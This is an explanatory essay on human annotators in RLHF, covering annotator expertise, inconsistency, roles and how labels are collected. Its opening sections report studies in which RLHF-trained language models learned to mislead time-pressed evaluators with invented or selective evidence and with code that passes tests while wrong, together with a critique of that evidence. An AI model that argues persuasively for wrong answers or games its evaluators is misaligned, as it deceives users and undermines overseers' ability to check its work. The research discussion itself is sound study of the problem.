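For the passages, the researchers hired 35 experienced readers through Upwork, a freelancing site, and gave them three minutes per answer. For the programs, 10 students of computer science or electronic engineering had ten minutes each and could run the code. The correct answers for the passages came from groups of three to five readers without time limits, and those for the programs came from an average of 34 tests per problem.

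| Task and source of the reward | Rise in approval | Wrong judgements before training | Wrong judgements after training | Rise in approval of wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passages, judgements of similar answers | 6.0 points | 42.9% | 58.5% | 24.1 points |
| Passages, general chatbot preferences | 9.4 points | 40.8% | 48.2% | 23.5 points |
| Programs, two easy tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% | 45.7% | 18.3 points |

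The models' accuracy barely improved. In the first row, readers judged the trained model less accurately than chance. Some of its arguments relied on invented or selective evidence. Programs written after training were harder to read and could pass every test a student wrote while still being wrong. Students wrote an average of only 2.4 simple tests per program, and the researchers had based the training reward on this habit.

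Wen and colleagues tested people who were short of time, many of whom had relevant skills, so the results don't show that laypeople are easier to mislead than specialists. A specialist with three minutes to check a long document might make similar mistakes.

The training also had serious faults. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the original training code and found that it had cut most passages short. They estimate that 86–88% of the questions could not be answered from the remaining text. The reward models were not given the passages, so they could reward an argument only for how it sounded. In a rerun of the original set-up, the trained model chose the same answer letter about 98% of the time.

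Chandna and colleagues then repeated the training on general chatbot preferences, with complete passages, a newer model and some smaller changes. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they kept the newer model but shortened the passages again, accuracy stayed close to chance. Even then, the reward no longer rose while accuracy fell, so the newer model or the smaller changes must also have mattered.

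They didn't repeat the human evaluation or rerun the other two settings, but they found that the code had also cut off around a third of the programming problems. Their results don't change the finding that people approved more wrong answers from these particular models, but do undermine it as evidence about ordinary RLHF, where developers would try to give the model and the reward model enough information. They accept that training on approval creates an incentive to mislead, and note that it has happened in deployed systems trained on user feedback.

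Human annotators can fail in a similar way to the code. A law professor who can't see the contract can't check a quotation from it, and may also reward the more fluent argument. Developers can therefore prevent some of these errors by giving annotators, whatever their expertise, the source and enough time to check it.

### Annotators who contradict themselves

Wen's raters judged answers that were either right or wrong. Many other annotation tasks have no agreed answer, and the same person may judge the same reply differently on another day. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, looked for this inconsistency in two public datasets. PRISM contains ratings of chatbot replies, and PluriHarms contains ratings from 0 to 100 of how harmful a request is.

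One PRISM annotator rated the same reply to "Hello" three times, giving it scores of 10, 50 and 100. Researchers classified 44 cases in which someone had rated an identical reply at least 15 points apart. They judged that in 25, the annotator had no real opinion to report, as with the greeting. In another 14, the annotator seemed to have formed a preference on the spot. For instance, a neutral reply about whether a celebrity is a good role model can seem balanced one day and evasive the next. The researchers attributed four cases to confusion about the task and one to a real but unsettled view. They based these categories on their own reading of the content, without asking the annotators.

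PluriHarms has no identical repeats, so the researchers compared requests with the same meaning and different wording. The two scores were within 15 points of each other in 71% of the 281 comparisons and more than 30 points apart in 17%. One annotator scored two versions of a request to defeat a nuclear reactor's safety systems at 100 and 0. The average scores for those versions also differed by 15 points, so the wording affected the group as a whole. The comparisons cover only three pairs of requests. Scores differed by more than 30 points in 24% and 22% of comparisons for the two technical pairs, and in 5% for the third.

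### What happens without the inconsistent annotators

Ghafouri and colleagues simulated panels of five people, a realistic number for RLHF, and report that removing highly inconsistent PluriHarms annotators reversed the majority judgement of harm for 18.6% of the requests. In an appendix, they count 17 reversals when they drew the panels only from the more consistent half of the annotators, and 11 when they drew them only from the less consistent half. We should expect some reversals with any smaller pool, so a random half of the annotators would be a useful comparison.

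The more consistent half of the annotators also rated requests as more harmful than the other half did, by an average of 13.2 points. The abstract presents this gap as the effect of removing inconsistent annotators, but if the halves are equal in size, removing the less consistent half would raise the overall average by only about 6.6 points.

"Inconsistent" has a different meaning here than it did for the repeated greeting. The researchers grouped the requests by theme, such as privacy or self-harm, and calculated

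inconsistency = variance of a person's scores within a theme / variance expected from a random selection of that person's scores.

An inconsistency near 1 means that a person's scores vary as much within a theme as across all the requests. But requests on one theme can differ greatly in how harmful they are. Suppose one annotator scores five privacy requests at 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90. The variance is 800, and if random selections of that annotator's scores also have a variance of 800, the inconsistency is 1. A second annotator scores the same requests at 80, 85, 90, 95 and 100, a variance of 50. If random selections of the second annotator's scores have a variance of 500, the inconsistency is 0.1. Yet the first annotator may be better at telling a mild request from a serious one, an ability that Weiss and colleagues regard as a sign of expertise.

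The 18.6% therefore shows that the choice of annotators can change the majority label, but not that the labels became more accurate. The researchers didn't train a model on the filtered labels, and they say the effect on reward models is still unknown.

### The trouble with one reliability score per person

Ghafouri and colleagues also tried to predict which of 97 PluriHarms annotators would be inconsistent, using psychological measures and facts such as age, sex, education, income, politics and religion. None was a statistically significant predictor at the usual 5% level, and the estimated effects were small. The predictors didn't include knowledge of the topic, so the result doesn't rule out an effect of expertise.

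In their model, inconsistency depends much more on the theme than on the person. Differences between themes account for about 51% of the remaining variance and differences between people for about 11%. The other 37% is unexplained.

Methods that give each annotator one reliability score have a problem when an annotator is more reliable on some topics than on others. Suppose an annotator is right 90% of the time about violence and guesses between two options about privacy. With equal numbers of questions on each topic, the single score would be 70%. Under the weighting rule from the previous section, the violence labels should get a weight of 2.2 and the privacy labels a weight of zero. A score of 70% gives both a weight of 0.85, so the learner relies too little on the violence labels and too much on the privacy guesses.

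Estimating skill separately for each kind of question, as Beliaev's method can do for demonstrators, suits this pattern better but needs more data from each person.

Liu and colleagues mention age and gender as examples of information a learner could use to estimate someone's rationality. If rationality behaves like inconsistency did on PluriHarms, such facts about annotators would add very little.

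### What the developer is asking for

Whether disagreement is an error depends on what the annotator's judgement is for. Coyne distinguishes three roles. An annotator can extend the designers' judgement to cases they have no time to consider, give evidence about something the designers don't know, whether a fact or a community's opinions, or exercise authority over how the system should behave. A chatbot's reply to a question about cooking chicken could raise all of these issues.

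| Question for the annotator | Role | Who is qualified | What to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the tone too casual for this product? | Extending the designers' judgement | Someone who can predict what the designers would say | Agreement with the designers |
| Is the stated cooking temperature safe? | Evidence about a fact | Someone who knows about food safety | Agreement among qualified people |
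| Would most people find the joke offensive? | Evidence about a community's views | A representative sample, or someone who knows the community well | Whether the sample is representative |
| Should the chatbot raise animal welfare when someone asks for a recipe? | Authority | A random or representative group whose decision the developer agrees to accept | How the developer chose the group |

Expertise means something different in each row. For tone, the best annotator is the one who knows the company's taste, and the designers can overrule any label they dislike. For the cooking temperature, the designers would be foolish to overrule a food scientist merely because they disagree. For animal welfare, a food scientist's opinion counts no more than anyone else's.

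Many projects mix these roles. The InstructGPT researchers wanted labels that reflected their own preferences, but also asked applicants how well they could recognize speech that different groups would find sensitive. Their instructions told annotators to make sure outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless". An annotator could take this as a request to apply company policy, their own opinion or the community's standards. Coyne suggests that such instructions may partly explain why annotators often disagree, but doesn't test this.

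Screening annotators for agreement with the designers conflicts most clearly with giving the annotators authority. If a company removes people who disagree with it, it can't claim that the remaining group speaks for the public. Coyne warns that developers could in this way appear to hand over responsibility while keeping control.

One of Coyne's examples shows how hard it can be to assign a role to annotators. He treats whether a chatbot should say who won the 2020 US election or decline to answer as a matter for public authority, although he accepts that the result is a fact. It helps to separate who won, which evidence settles, from whether the chatbot should discuss it, which a representative group could decide. Someone still has to decide which questions are factual, and a developer who classifies a question that way excludes the public from answering it.

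### Is a label an answer or a lesson?

An annotator who knows that a model will learn from a label may choose the label for its effect on the model. Suppose one reply is correct but curt, and another is friendly but contains a small error. The annotator would rather receive the correct reply, but picks the friendly one because the chatbot has been too curt all day. They want the chatbot to become friendlier than it is now. The usual Boltzmann formula treats the label as a report of which reply the annotator prefers, under which the label implies that friendliness outweighs the error.

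People behave differently when they think they are training an AI. Treiman, Ho and Kool (2024), in *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making*, ran five studies with the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split some money. If the other player rejects the proposal, neither gets anything. Communications of the ACM reports that participants who believed they were training an AI were more likely to reject unfair offers, even at a cost to themselves.

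Suppose someone rejects an offer of $2 out of $10. An AI that takes this choice literally would conclude that avoiding the unfair split is worth at least $2 to them. If they would have accepted the offer without an AI watching, that conclusion is wrong about their everyday choices, though it may be what they wanted to teach.

These participants may not have wanted to teach anything. According to WashU's *Humans change their own behavior when training AI*, the researchers didn't ask about motives, and the experiment may just have brought out a natural dislike of unfair offers. Participants also kept up the behaviour after it no longer served a purpose, which looks more like habit than deliberate teaching. Rejecting money is also a different task from comparing two chatbot replies.

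### Making labels fit the learner

A learner can draw the wrong conclusion even from an honest answer if it is wrong about how the annotator reached that answer. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025) studied this with clips of a vehicle in a grid. Each move subtracts 1 point, each coin adds 1, and reaching the goal adds 50.

Suppose the vehicle starts ten squares from the goal. In one clip, it makes three moves away from the goal and collects two coins, for a total of −1. In another, it makes three moves towards the goal and collects nothing, for a total of −3. An annotator who adds up the points in each clip will prefer the first, but one who judges the decisions will prefer the second, because the vehicle can finish with at most 36 points after the first clip and 40 after the second.

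With β = 1, the Boltzmann formula predicts that people choose the first clip 88% of the time if they add up points and 2% of the time if they judge decisions. A learner that wrongly assumes the annotator added up points might infer from a preference for the second clip that coins are bad, or that squares near the goal are valuable in themselves.

The researchers tried to make people's labels fit the learner's assumption. They displayed the relevant totals, trained people to calculate them, or changed the question. The neutral question was "Which path do you prefer?" The alternatives asked which path had "better immediate outcomes" or reflected "better decision-making". Everyone first learned how the game awarded points, so the researchers could compare the learner's inferences with the actual scoring rules.

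| Change | People per group | Effect on labels | Effect on the learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Display the totals | 39 to 43 | Better fit for both points and decisions | Better for both |
| Train people in the same game | 10 | Better fit for both | Worse for points, better for decisions |
| Train people, then switch to a new game | 10 | Better fit for points, no clear change for decisions | Better for both |
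| Change the question | 9 | Slightly better fit for points, no significant change for decisions | Better for both |

The training in judging decisions may have been too tiring to carry over to a new game, since people in that group reported more trouble concentrating. They also had less room to improve, because untrained people already tended to judge decisions. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues conclude that every kind of training led to better learned rewards, but their results show an exception when people learned to add up points and stayed in the same game.

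In a further experiment, the researchers added tunnels that sent the vehicle to a random place. Good decisions could now have bad results, just as a bad decision, such as buying a lottery ticket, can have a good one. They asked "Which path do you prefer to start with?" to make people consider the reward and where the vehicle ended up, but the new question significantly shifted people's labels towards judging decisions instead.

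The groups were small, and the tests appear to treat each label as independent although ten people supplied about 500 of them. The evidence is therefore weaker than the reported p-values suggest. It also comes from grids, whereas most chatbot training compares single replies, for which the different ways of judging largely coincide. The researchers expect their approach to be more useful for longer tasks. For example, an annotator comparing two recordings of an AI agent's work could judge either the result or the decisions that led to it.

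### Choices in building an annotator pool

#### Whom to recruit

Specialists are most valuable where ordinary annotators tend to make the same mistake. At $250 an hour, a comparison that takes a specialist ten minutes costs about $42. Ghafouri and colleagues estimate budgets at $0.50 per label, so the same money would buy 83 ordinary labels. If each of 83 people is right 60% of the time and they err independently, their majority is right about 97% of the time. If a convincing error lowers each person's accuracy to 41.5%, as in Wen's worst case, the majority is right about 6% of the time, and a developer can't correct the mistake by hiring more of the same people.

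Giving annotators more time and better sources might help as much as requiring a qualification, and could cost less. Even before the model's training, Wen's time-limited readers were wrong on more than 40% of the passages, judged against groups of readers with no time limit. A developer could therefore test ordinary annotators under good conditions before paying for specialists.

#### What to tell annotators

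Instructions should make the annotator's role clear. The same person could reasonably choose different replies when asked "Which reply fits our policy?", "Which reply is medically correct?" and "Which reply should the chatbot be allowed to give?" The results with the vehicle suggest that a small change of wording can improve what a learner infers but can also have unexpected effects, so a developer should try out the wording on a small group first.

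It is less clear how much developers should tell annotators about the training itself. Annotators who know that their labels will shape a model may try to teach it, but hiding the training could deprive them of the chance to object. Treiman, Ho and Kool (2026), in *Opting In?*, point out that asking for consent can also change the data, because people who agree may differ from those who refuse. Developers could limit confusion between preference and teaching by asking annotators separately which reply they prefer and how the chatbot should change.

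#### What to record

A developer needs to know who gave each label, what the question was about and which instructions the annotator saw. Without the topic, the developer can't tell when an annotator is reliable on questions about violence but guesses on questions about privacy.

Repeating questions is a cheap way to check whether annotators are consistent, though consistent annotators can still be wrong. In an example from Ghafouri and colleagues, repeating 5% of a 10,000-label project adds $250 to a budget of $5,000. They recommend at least 15 to 20 repeats per annotator, which is enough to detect someone who answers at random, but little more. If a person gives the same answer on 16 out of 20 repeats, their true consistency rate could plausibly be anywhere from 58% to 92%. Estimating that rate for each topic would take many more repeats.

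It seems useful to know how strongly an annotator prefers a reply, but this is difficult to measure. *ResponseRank* (2025) tested two measures on MultiPref, a dataset of comparisons by crowdworkers with different levels of expertise. Response time was not a useful measure there, perhaps because annotators also had to fill in other fields. Using annotators' own statements of whether their preference was clear or slight improved a reward model's score by 0.6 percentage points, which could easily be due to chance (p = 0.41).

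Payment can distort reports of confidence too. Wen's programming students earned $9 for a correct judgement with full confidence and $1 for a wrong one. With 75% confidence, they earned $4 or $2, and choosing "unsure" earned them $2. A student who was guessing could therefore expect $5 by claiming to be certain, $3 by claiming 75% confidence, and $2 by choosing "unsure". Wen and colleagues wanted to discourage "unsure" answers, and they warn against reading the reported confidence levels as true probabilities.

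#### Whom to route questions to

A developer can save money by sending only some comparisons to specialists. Disagreement among ordinary annotators is an obvious way to choose which ones, but it misses mistakes that most annotators share. Suppose five annotators independently judge each reply, each with a 41.5% chance of being right, and the developer sends three-to-two splits to a specialist. The specialist will see 59% of the replies. In another 31%, at least four annotators will agree on the wrong answer, and nobody will check it. That percentage would be higher if the annotators influenced one another or had the same misconception.

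The developer could therefore also send specialists a random sample of comparisons, along with every comparison on topics where earlier samples revealed many errors. This fits the finding that inconsistency varies more by topic than by person. However, someone would first have to sort the questions by topic, and they could misclassify a medical question that looks like a request for reassurance.

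Specialists have no more authority than anyone else on contested values. A food scientist can estimate how many people fall ill after eating undercooked chicken, but that estimate doesn't determine how much risk a chatbot should let an adult take. Coyne's account suggests asking the scientist about the danger and a representative group about the policy. The group's decision could still depend on how the question is worded, as the reactor ratings did, so the developer should ask it in more than one way.
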